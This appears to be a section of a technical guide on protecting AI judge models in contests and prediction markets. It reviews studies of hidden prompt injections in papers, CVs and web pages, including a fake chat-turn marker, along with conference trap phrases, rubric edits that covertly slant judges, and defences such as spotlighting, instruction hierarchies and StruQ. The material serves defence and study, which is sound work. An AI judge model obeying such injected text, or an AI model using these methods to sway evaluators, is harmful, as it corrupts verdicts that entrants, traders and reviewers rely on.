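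Collu and colleagues took 26 rejected papers, hid a request for a good rating on the first page of each PDF, and uploaded the files by hand, as a hurried reviewer would. The hidden text began with an imitation of the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. They had GPT-4o review each paper ten times with each of four prompts written by researchers, then repeated the test with two of the papers on OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

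Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. Eight open models reviewed 200 documents, and five proprietary models reviewed 50 of them. Each model scored documents from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and a total above 20 meant acceptance. Thirty of the 200 documents were empty conference templates, so the results do not come only from real papers.

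| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Share of papers accepted, without and with a request for high scores | GPT-5-mini: 54% and 100%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 94% and 100%; Llama 3.1 70B: 14% and 17% |
| Collu and colleagues | Average rating out of 10, without hidden text and with the more effective of two requests | GPT-4o: 7.9 and 9.8; o3: 6.4 and 9.4; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 7.2 and 8.2 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Largest rise in the share of papers accepted, among 15 kinds of hidden text | Mistral Small: 86 points; Qwen3-30B: 38; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 13; Claude Haiku 4.5: 2; GPT-5: 0 |

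Some injections had little effect because the model already rated the papers highly, which left little room for a higher score. Before the main experiment, Collu and colleagues gave GPT-4o two rejected papers, and it rated them 8.3 and 8.0 on average. With an instruction like those found on arXiv, the averages were 8.7 and 8.0. In Keuper's test, six of the ten models accepted at least 85 percent of papers without any manipulation, although the prompt gave the conference's acceptance rate as below 25 percent. The human reviewers' first ratings were positive in 43 percent of cases.

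Keuper's requests for low scores reduced acceptance to 0 percent in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the request for high scores had added only six points. In the contest, a rival who can post a comment on an entrant's page may therefore be able to make the entry lose. Testing only for raised scores would underestimate that risk.

A model's favourable starting scores only partly explain why some hidden instructions fail. In the main experiment by Collu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave an average score of 7.9 before any injection, and their hidden requests still raised it to 9.0 and 9.8. They also tested all five wordings from arXiv on two papers and found no measurable effect. They suggest that these wordings failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request for strengths and weaknesses and lacked the imitation marker. Their own text did not contradict the task and read like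 an additional user preference. A longer text by Rui Ye's group had some effect without a marker, though less than the text by Collu and colleagues. Lin likewise found that hidden text changed nothing when the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism.

The setup may matter as much as the model, as with the prompt templates that Li, Xu and colleagues tested. Three studies tested GPT-5-mini and got different results. In Keuper's study, a plain request at the start of the text raised acceptance from 54 to 100 percent. In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, white text at the end of the last page never changed a decision, though it raised some total scores by up to 1.8 points out of 35. Zhu and colleagues found that general requests had only minor effects, while instructions about particular fields of the review changed both the rating and the listed weaknesses. The studies differed in the position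 and wording of the text, the reviewing prompt and the scale, so nobody can say which of these caused the different results.

A model whose scores do not move is not necessarily robust. In Keuper's test, three of the models that barely reacted to the hidden request (DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B) also often failed to follow the reviewer's instructions. In 56 to 70 percent of cases, they gave ratings that are not on the conference's scale.

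### Conferences that hide instructions themselves

One author who had hidden such text defended it in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The author compared it to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules". Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would only reveal that a reviewer had used a model, whereas the instructions in the 18 papers all served the author.

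ICML made the same distinction in July 2025. In ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers call it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt to obtain a favourable review, but they accept hidden prompts meant to detect model use. They do not accept the excuse that reviewers were forbidden to use models, since offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer is not allowed to take it. They did not reject the papers they had found, because the conference was about a week away, but they reported the cases to the conference's board. Under the later, stricter rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, organisers can reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection, whether or not every co-author knew about it. The author in the APA blog had not asked the co-authors beforehand.

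In 2026 ICML set traps of its own. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies for reviewers. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

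The random draw protects honest reviewers. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who developed the method, warn against looking for words that are typical of language models, because a person who naturally writes that way would come under suspicion every time. A random phrase has nothing to do with anyone's style. Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among those ten is

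$$\frac{10}{170{,}000}\times\frac{9}{169{,}999}\approx 3\times 10^{-9}$$

Even across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 4,000. For the reviews under the ban, ICML calculated a family-wise error rate (the probability of at least one false accusation across all the tests) of 0.0001. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

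With a small set of possible phrases, chance matches are harder to rule out across many reviews. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive) at 5 percent over 10,000 reviews, a chance match on any one review must be rarer than 1 in 200,000. One scheme by Rao and colleagues had only 1,200 possible opening phrases, so no match could have met that standard. They developed a less conservative test that also limits the family-wise error rate.

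ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 percent of all reviews. It expelled 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews were flagged. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the flagged reviewers. These reviewers were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions, since ICML requires almost every paper to have an author who reviews other papers (Library Learning Space, 2026).

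The result is strong evidence that the flagged reviewers had given a paper to a language model, but it does not show how much of a review the model wrote or whether the review was any good. It is also a poor estimate of how many reviewers broke the rule, because the trap was publicly known for almost all of the review period and a careful reviewer could avoid it. Only reviews under the ban counted, so the share of violations among those reviews was higher than 1 percent, but ICML did not publish it.

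ICML's trials show that hidden text in a PDF still reached and influenced leading models in early 2026, but not how easily such text changes a score. Lin cites a 98.6 percent success rate from Rao and colleagues as evidence that such attacks work, but that figure is the share of generated reviews that contained a planted citation. A model that follows a hidden instruction to add a harmless phrase may still not follow one to praise a bad paper.

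NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used similar traps in 2026. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) prohibits authors from injecting prompts and reviewers from sharing submissions with unapproved models. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover said that a trap presuming bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same hidden text in all four papers she was reviewing and in her own, and argued that traps do not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that he had rarely seen such strong support for a measure, because people were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

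Reviewers may also blame authors for hidden text that the organiser inserted. Auer saw the text after converting a PDF to a Word file, blamed the authors and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may never find out. An organiser who sets traps should therefore record the text inserted in each file, so that it can clear an author at once. Any judge model the organiser uses should receive the original file without the trap.

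The rules vary elsewhere. Lin cites a survey of the 100 leading medical journals, in which 46 percent banned AI in peer review, 32 percent allowed limited use and 22 percent gave no guidance. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a model review every paper alongside the human reviewers. The model gave no scores, so hidden text in a paper could not raise them, although it could still make the model's review more favorable.

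### Web pages and job applications

The same tricks appeared on web pages earlier. In March 2023, Murray recounts, the researcher Mark Riedl added white text to his home page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to repeat a false statement about him. Later that year, news media reported that job applicants were hiding text in their CVs to influence automated screening. Murray's own web searches found 65 CVs with hidden instructions, nearly all to recommend the candidate, as well as theses, a book chapter and blog posts. One blog contained a hidden request to contact the owner's server, which would reveal that a model had read the page. These finds confirm that people hide instructions in documents, but not how often, since Murray searched for known phrases. They also don't show that any employer's system followed the instructions.

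A live page, unlike an uploaded file, can change after the verdict, so an entrant could win with one version and replace it an hour later. In a prediction market, a trader who can edit the page that settles the question only needs a false statement to stay up until the program fetches it. The statement could be in plain view and contain no instructions.

Nodes can receive different versions of a page even from an honest site, and some sites vary their pages to deceive. In cloaking, a site shows search engines one page and human visitors another to rank higher. Murray notes that researchers detect cloaking by comparing the page a crawler receives with the page in a visitor's browser. Murray applied the same idea to hidden prompts. A sponsor therefore can't verify what the contract fetched by opening the link in a browser.

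### A procedure for pages and files

The developer should choose sources before the program fetches any pages, and publish the list of acceptable sites before the contest or market opens. A list written later invites disputes and can favour one side. Each site needs its own row in the inventory of the prompt. If a news page has a comment section, the program should take only the article. Questions of fact need at least two sources with separate editors, and two sites that copied the same agency report count as one source. Using a panel of models adds little protection if they all read the same false page. A list of approved sites excludes some honest publishers, and it does not help if someone breaks into an approved site. A contest entry has only one original, so a second source can confirm facts about the work but can't replace it.

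The program should fetch the page once, at the deadline, and save exactly what it received. A complete record contains the original file, a screenshot of the rendered page, the extracted text, the address, the time and the version of the extractor. Every model and person who later handles the case should use this copy. On a blockchain, where storage is expensive, the contract can keep a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and store the file itself elsewhere. The entrant should be able to view the copy before judging begins, because a failed download could otherwise make an honest entrant lose the prize.

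If only one party fetches a page, that party can falsify the evidence. Several nodes can each fetch the page and compare results, but they should compare the main text rather than hashes of the whole page, which will differ because of advertisements and timestamps. If the site serves the same false version to all data centres, nodes running there will agree on it, and only a fetch from an ordinary home connection may reveal the difference. A saved copy of the page preserves any injection in it, which helps an investigation but does not protect the verdict.

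Next comes the comparison of the rendered page with the extracted text. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this in small blocks:

1. It extracts a block of text and looks for phrases that resemble known instructions to a model.
2. If it finds one, it locates the smallest area of the page that contains the block and renders that area as a picture.
3. It runs OCR on the picture.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

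The areas must be small because a hidden phrase could otherwise match a visible copy elsewhere on the page. Before rendering a PDF, the tool also switches on all layers and enlarges the page to show text outside its edges. It found the hidden text in all 26 files that Murray made to cover the methods in the table above. Among the 3,257 ICML papers, it raised three false alarms (0.092 percent), all caused by OCR errors. Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a laptop, which is acceptable for a contest but slow for a service that handles thousands of files an hour.

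PhantomLint also detected the hidden text in all 113 real documents in which Murray had confirmed it by hand. This result is less impressive because Murray had found most of these documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's own list. Hidden text with unfamiliar wording would not match any phrase on the list, so the tool would never compare it with the picture. A judging system that handles few documents can skip the phrase search and compare every block. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose a check of this kind for peer review, with a separate test of whether the recovered text resembles an instruction.

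Comparing every block will raise more alarms, many of them false. Web pages hide menus until a visitor opens them and include descriptions of images for blind readers. Scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, although this layer normally matches the picture and should pass. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested how well software can tell harmless files from manipulated ones, using 29,322 generated one-page PDFs in which each manipulated file was paired with a harmless one made from the same document. Structural features alone, such as off-page or invisible text, did not separate the two groups well. A detector that combined these features with the wording classified 95.9 percent of a balanced test set correctly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that this result does not show the detector would work on new kinds of attack or on real files. A mismatch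 is therefore a reason to have a person look at the file, not proof of cheating.

A developer could also give the judge model only the OCR text, so that white or covered text never reaches it. Collu and colleagues object that OCR makes mistakes and loses the figures and formatting that a reviewer of a scientific paper needs. OCR can also pick up text that people would miss. The program Murray used could read off-white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. A system that relies on OCR alone also wouldn't detect an attempt to hide text, which the sponsor would probably want to know about.

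The last step before judging is to extract the relevant facts and give the judge model those facts instead of the page. To settle a market on a football match, the model needs the two teams, the date, the score and the source. Ordinary code can check that the date is valid and that two sources report the same score. If a language model does the extraction, injected text can influence that model too, so it should have no other task and return only values in a fixed format. Extraction suits questions of fact much better than questions of quality. For the contest, this step could extract the publication date and the number of photographs, but a judge still has to look at the photographs.

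None of these steps detects a false statement that is visible on the page. Suppose the entrant falsely claims on their page that the work won a national prize in March. The sentence looks the same in the picture and in the extracted text, the saved copy preserves it, and the extraction step correctly returns it as a claim on the page. Someone has to ask the organisation that awards the prize to find out that the claim is false.

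## Writing and protecting the judging criteria

A false claim to have won a national prize helps an entrant only if the guidelines reward prizes. The guidelines determine how much everything else in the prompt counts, so someone who can influence them may not need to alter an entry to change the verdict.

### Three routes into the criteria

The contest's sponsor writes the criteria and keeps any prize money that nobody wins, so the sponsor can avoid paying out by demanding "exceptional originality" without defining it. A sponsor who wants a friend to win can reward a feature that only the friend's work has, such as photographs of a particular harbour in winter. A prediction market has the same conflict of interest if the person who writes its resolution rules also bets on the outcome.

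An employee or contractor with edit rights, or someone with a stolen password, can also change honestly written guidelines later. The change can be small. For example, a new line asking entrants to avoid unnecessary explanation sounds like good editing, but it lowers the scores of photographers who document how they took each picture.

An entrant cannot edit the guidelines but can claim in the description that the sponsor has revised them, and then list the supposed new ones. The work on role confusion suggests that the model may treat such a list as genuine. The stored guidelines don't change, so an auditor who checks only those finds nothing wrong.

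### Authority and reach

Entries aren't supposed to contain instructions, so a well-trained judge model may ignore one that appears there, and a filter may detect it. Neither safeguard applies to the judging criteria, which consist of instructions the model is supposed to follow. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) note in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that the criteria also define the correct verdict. If the criteria assign a 9 to winter harbours, 9 is the correct score, and an auditor needs an independent idea of a good entry to see the problem. The model's duty to follow its criteria is consistent with Maloyan and Namiot's finding that attacks through the system prompt are more effective than attacks through submitted content.

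A sentence in the guidelines enters the prompt for every entry on every node, whereas a hidden sentence on one entrant's page affects only that entry. With 400 entries and five nodes, a slanted guideline would enter 2,000 prompts. The validators may then all agree with the leader because their prompts all contain that guideline.

### Ambiguous rules

Ambiguous criteria can cause a wrong verdict even if no sentence in them is biased. Suppose a market asks whether a new bridge will "open by 30 June". The mayor cuts a ribbon on 29 June, but traffic starts on 3 July, and the rules don't specify which event counts. The judge model has to choose a reading, and its verdict may not mention that there was a choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls one form of this "normative smuggling", because the verdict appears to follow directly from the rubric. A trader who can query the same model in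 advance can learn which reading it tends to choose, and if that trader also wrote the rules, they may have left the gap deliberately.

Agreement among models doesn't show that they have read the criteria correctly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that left out a citation. All six graders, three human examiners and three language models, noticed the omission, but the regulations didn't say how to mark such an answer. One examiner read them strictly, the other two gave a mark in an upper band, and the three models chose the middle. A panel of those models would have been unanimous in a reading that none of the examiners shared.

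A market's creator can close many gaps in the rules by naming the event, the deciding source and the time zone, and by stating how the market resolves if sources conflict or the event never happens. Before the market opens, several people should apply the rules to invented outcomes, including a ribbon-cutting with no traffic. If they disagree, the rules need more work. The rules should also allow the answer "unclear", so that the model doesn't have to answer yes or no in a doubtful case.

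### Rubric-induced preference drift

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied how much damage an editor can do by changing only the judging criteria. Their judge model receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer according to a written rubric. The judge's owners check each new rubric on a benchmark of cases where they know which answer people preferred, then use it on other cases, called the target, without checking it there. The editor has small samples from both sets.

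Let $R$ be the original rubric and $R'$ the edited one, and let $\mathrm{Agr}$ be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with a trusted reference, here the human preferences. Rubric-induced preference drift occurs when both of these conditions hold:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R';\ \text{target}) < \mathrm{Agr}(R;\ \text{target}) - \tau$$

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R';\ \text{benchmark}) \geq \mathrm{Agr}(R;\ \text{benchmark}) - \epsilon$$

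Here $\tau$ is the margin that the loss on the target must exceed, and $\epsilon$ is the small drop on the benchmark that the owners would tolerate. The edited rubric therefore passes the owners' benchmark test but performs worse on the target. In the contest, last year's entries could be the benchmark and this year's the target.

The researchers built four pairs of benchmark and target, two on helpfulness and two on harmlessness, from five public collections of human preferences: UltraFeedback, ChatbotArena, RMB, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. Each test used 1,000 cases each from the benchmark and the target. The main judge was Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The last three columns of the table show how much of the loss remained with each of three common safeguards.

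| Target cases | Benchmark agreement, before and after | Target agreement, before and after | Loss on target, in points | Loss with worked examples | Loss with three judges voting | Loss with a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 72.8%, 73.2% | 61.9%, 52.4% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 72.8%, 72.1% | 59.1%, 54.5% | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
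| Harmlessness, RMB | 68.6%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 54.7% | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4%, 69.1% | 69.8%, 62.7% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

In the worst case, the judge's agreement with the reference fell from four cases in five to slightly more than the half expected from random picks, even though its benchmark result improved.

The edited rubrics also worked on models they were not written for. With Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, target agreement fell in all eight combinations, by 2.1 to 21.7 points, while benchmark agreement never fell by more than 1.5 points. Validators in a network can therefore make the same error even if they run different models.

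A careful reader might not object to such an edit. In blind comparisons, human judges and two language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. The edits changed which qualities counted most. In one example, the original and edited standards both sound reasonable, but they led the judge to different answers to a question about whether the model cheats at games. The judge chose an answer that explained why cheating is unfair under the original rubric, as the human reference did, but chose a bare denial under the edited one because the denial engaged less with the question.

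If developers train a model on the verdicts, the drift can persist in that model even after they restore the original rubric. Ding and colleagues labelled 20,000 pairs of answers from each domain with both rubrics and trained models on the labels. On target cases, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the model trained with the edited rubric over its counterpart in only 40.2 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7 percent of harmlessness comparisons. The models trained with the edited rubric also did worse on benchmark cases, even when they had trained only on those. A developer who used the contest's verdicts to train a cheaper judge would copy the slant into the new judge.

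Of the three safeguards, checking the rubric against a second benchmark helped most in three of the four pairs. It didn't help in the worst case, where the rubric passed both benchmarks and still led to a loss of 27.9 points. Having three different models vote recovered at most 3.7 points, and adding correctly judged examples to the prompt made one result slightly worse.

There is little evidence for deliberate drift. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues bases its whole category of rubric manipulation on this study. The study measured choices between two answers, so it doesn't show how many contest entries an edited guideline would raise from a score of 6 to 7.

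### Reversed criteria and unchanged verdicts

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that reversing a criterion often doesn't change a judge's verdict, even though small edits can steer a judge this far. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the criteria, and had Qwen2.5-7B decide whether an answer met a criterion. In 1,000 conversations, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped as expected in 16.8 percent of pairs when a Gemma model had written the answers, and in 32.2 percent when a Llama model had.

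In most of the other pairs, the judge returned "not satisfied" both times (82.4 percent of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7 percent for Llama). Some of these double rejections may be correct. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but an answer can still fail both versions. For example, if one criterion asks for advice to get a vaccine and its reverse asks for advice against it, an answer that mentions no vaccine fails both. The judge was also a small model from an older generation, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

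Another of their experiments suggests that the judge was responding to the wording of the criteria. They trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy on HealthBench was between 80 and 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. Some criteria are harder to meet, which may explain part of this result.

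Weng and colleagues tested how the same judges responded to changes in a policy's meaning and in its wording. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a safety policy, then called the actions safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to the policy's meaning. For three of the four small models, moving an exception to the front of the policy also changed verdicts 6 to 9 percentage points more often than identical reruns did, even though three annotators had agreed that these rewrites preserved the meaning.

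The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did better. The lenient policy changed 59 percent of its verdicts, while rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed no more verdicts than a rerun did. Even so, 31 percent of its changed verdicts came from these equivalent rewrites on cases that human annotators found clear.

Criteria can influence a judge's verdicts even when it doesn't follow them closely, because they affect it in more than one way. Their general tone can make the model stricter or more likely to favour short answers, which changes many close verdicts even if the model doesn't read the criteria exactly. To apply a reversed criterion correctly, however, the model has to find the relevant fact in the answer and interpret the "not" correctly. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a judge of Korean customer support that identified the right behaviour and wrote a correct rationale,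 but still applied a negated rule the wrong way round. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own scores on the individual criteria explain between 10 and 74 percent of the variation in their overall verdicts, depending on the model, with the rest due to something other than the listed criteria.

The figures are also compatible. A 9.5-point loss can come from fewer than one changed verdict in ten, and a judge that misses most reversals can still change that many. The 27.9-point loss requires more than a quarter of verdicts to change, but that figure comes from a different judge and task.

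This combination puts an honest sponsor at a disadvantage. An editor can slant the contest just by shifting the judge's general tendency, but a sponsor who adds a rule against rewarding claims about prizes needs the judge to apply it exactly, which judges do less reliably.

### A procedure for criteria

**Drafting.** Each guideline should state one requirement that a reader can check against the entry, and should word it affirmatively. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* recommends affirmative wording for Korean rubrics in particular, because negation lowered agreement much more in Korean than in English. Checkable requirements also help when entrants write with the same model that judges them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges were less biased towards their own output on more verifiable criteria.

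*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes defects a reviewer can look for: duplicates that count one quality twice, requirements that don't belong to the task, and proxies such as length or keywords. Omissions also matter, because judges with a rubric tend to overlook qualities it doesn't mention, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Curse of Knowledge*. A bad rubric can be worse than none. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cite a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6 percent without a rubric to 42.9 percent with one that a model had generated naively. A sponsor who has a model write the guidelines should therefore compare the results with those from a prompt without guidelines.

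Guidelines can also limit the model's discretion. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had models rate the difficulty of 378 actions in a simulated crisis, with the dice rolls fixed. When the models adjusted a number from a rulebook, a rerun changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes. When they chose the number without a rulebook, a rerun changed 14 to 16 percent. Epstein measured only stability, and a rulebook can lead models to the same wrong rating every time.

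Whoever writes the judging criteria should not profit from the verdicts. The contract can lock up the prize money and send any unpaid part to the next contest, so that the sponsor gains nothing from low scores. A person with no tie to the entrants should approve the guidelines. A market's creator shouldn't bet in that market, although a ban is hard to enforce on a blockchain. Epstein also proposes that someone who didn't write the rubric audit the judging, and that evaluators publish a statement of how they graded. Neither proposal has been tested yet.

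**Fixing and publishing the text.** The sponsor should publish the guidelines before submissions open, since a sponsor who has seen the entries can write guidelines to suit one of them. The contract should then block changes. Each node can compare a hash of the guidelines with the published hash before it builds the prompt, and store the hash with the verdict. This check detects later edits, but not guidelines that were slanted from the start or an entrant's false claim that the guidelines have changed.

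The policy's version number belongs in the stored record, not in the prompt. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. The 10.5 percent came from a model that changed 6.8 percent of its verdicts in identical reruns.

**Reviewing and testing changes.** A second person with no stake in the result should compare the old and new texts line by line, ask who gains from each change and record why it was made. Because readers tended to prefer the edited rubrics in the study by Ding and colleagues, every change also needs a test on real cases. The organiser can take entries from earlier rounds, have independent people score them, and run the model on them several times with each version of the guidelines. The comparison should show which verdicts changed and which kinds of entrant gained or lost,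 because an average can hide a slant against one group.

The test cases have to resemble those that the system will judge. Keeping them secret from the editor is not enough, because the edited rubrics also passed when tested on benchmark cases not used in the editing. There also have to be enough test cases, because a loss of 9.5 points is 19 verdicts out of 200 but only about three out of 30, which could easily be chance.

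Edits that look harmless need the same test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and changed only the wording of its prompt. The share of answers judged harmful moved by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 points from surface rewording alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change depending on the other criteria in the same prompt, so the organiser should retest the whole set even if only one criterion has changed.

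**Reversal tests** check whether the model applies the guidelines at all. A judge that ignored the guidelines would pass any test that rewords them without changing their meaning, so the organiser also needs to test changes that should alter the verdict.

| Change to the guidelines | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None; run the same text again | Few changes | Verdicts vary by chance |
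| Same meaning in other words or another order | No more changes than in the rerun | Wording affects the verdict |
| One criterion negated | The verdict on that criterion flips | The model isn't applying the criterion |
| A more lenient standard | Scores stay the same or rise | The model misreads the standard |
| Scale reversed, so that 0 is best | The same score after conversion | The model relies on the number more than on its description |

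In the negation test, every entry must meet exactly one of the two versions of the criterion, such as "The photographs show the harbour in winter" and "The photographs do not show the harbour in winter". The program converts a score $s$ from a reversed scale of 0 to 10 by calculating $10 - s$.

Rerunning a judge with nothing changed gives the baseline for all the other tests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scoring scale for seven judges. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score in 97.7 percent of cases when the scale stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 did so in 86.2 percent. When the scale was reversed and the scores converted back, they matched in 80.8 percent of cases for Gemma and 81.9 percent for GPT-5.4. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, a difference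 that the reversed-scale results alone would not show.

If a criterion fails, the organiser can rewrite it, split it in two or try another model. Ordinary code should handle anything it can check, such as a deadline or the number of photographs.

### The cost to legitimate revision

Rules that stop dishonest edits to the judging criteria also delay honest ones. Suppose that after 100 entries the sponsor notices that the guidelines reward the number of photographs, and entrants have begun to pad their pages. Padded entries will win if the guidelines stay the same, but changing them means the first 100 entrants worked to a standard that no longer applies. The fairest solution is to publish the amended guidelines, let everyone revise their entry, and judge all entries under the same version. This takes time, and honest entrants have to redo some of their work.

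Judging criteria are harder to fix in a market, because traders have already bought at prices that reflect the old text. Any clarification moves money from some traders to others. The rules should specify in advance who may clarify them and until when, and provide for refunds if the wording doesn't determine the outcome.

Keeping the same criteria for years also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the set fails to predict at all. A platform that uses one set for photographs, essays and software should expect to revise it, although the proof doesn't show that the guidelines for a photography contest will fail. The best time to revise criteria is between rounds, when nobody has submitted anything.

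Testing also takes work, about 67 hours in total for one set of reference scores if two people each spend ten minutes on each of 200 entries. A platform can reuse those scores to test later changes. A small contest may do better to keep its guidelines unchanged during a round and have a person check the winning entries before it pays.

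## Separating instructions from the material to be judged

Even if nobody has tampered with the guidelines, the judge model has to tell them apart from the entrants' text in the same prompt. A developer can mark the entrants' text, use a model trained to give such text less authority, screen it for injections, or have a second model read it and pass only a few facts to the judge. These defences can be used whichever channel the text came through. Researchers designed most of them for agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account, and some protect a judge much less well.

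### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence is to put the entrant's text between two tags, called delimiters, and tell the model that everything between them is material to score. An entrant who knows the closing tag can copy it into the text, so that whatever follows seems to come from the contest. The program can prevent this by generating a random tag for each verdict. In prompt sandwiching, a related technique, the program repeats the request after the entrant's text.

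Spotlighting, a technique developed by Microsoft researchers, can mark untrusted text throughout instead of only at its borders. One version replaces each space in the text with an unusual character. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), Spotlighting originally cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 percent to below 2 percent, but its developers warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

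In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. They tested Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Standard attacks succeeded in as few as 1 percent of cases, but an automated search that kept revising the attack text succeeded in more than 95 percent. The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. One attack that beat prompt sandwiching presented the malicious task as a step that the user's own task required, so repeating the user's task didn't help.

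These attackers had plenty of computing power and many tries. An entrant who can submit only once and gets no score back is in a weaker position. But if the prompt and the model are public, as they often are on a blockchain, the entrant can test attacks on a copy of the system first.

Marking takes so little effort that the contest should use it anyway. David C notes that even putting outside text in XML tags can help. However, a mark between all the words could interfere when a judge has to assess spacing, punctuation or layout. The developer should compare the scores of clean entries with and without the marks.

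### Ranking instructions by source

Chat models receive a prompt as a series of messages, each with a role such as system, developer, user or tool. Laboratories train them on conversations in which these messages conflict and reward them for obeying the one whose role ranks higher. The contest benefits from this training if it puts its request and guidelines in the developer message and the entrant's text in a lower-ranking one. Sending everything as a single user message loses this protection.

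OpenAI gave GPT-5-mini extra training on conflicts between instructions. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user and from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. Results in science and mathematics hardly changed. OpenAI lists the model's win rate in chat against the older model o1 under the heading "No capability regressions", although it fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

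The ranking can fail if the model mistakes who wrote a passage, as Ye and colleagues found with text in the style of a model's own reasoning. More training seems to reduce this weakness. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker discovered injections of the same kind. Their success rate reached 95 percent or more against GPT-5.1 but was less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. An entrant's false claim to have taken every photograph in one night doesn't contradict anything in the developer's message, so the ranking doesn't guard against it. The ranking even gives a slanted guideline from the sponsor more authority, because the guideline now has the developer's rank.

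### Training a model on separated inputs

StruQ trains the model to separate instructions from data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), StruQ's developers reserve special tokens to mark the border between the two. They start with a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions and train it on two kinds of example. In the clean examples, the model follows a legitimate instruction. In the others, the data also contains an instruction, and the correct response is to ignore it. When the model is in use, a filter deletes the reserved tokens from incoming text so that nobody can forge a border.

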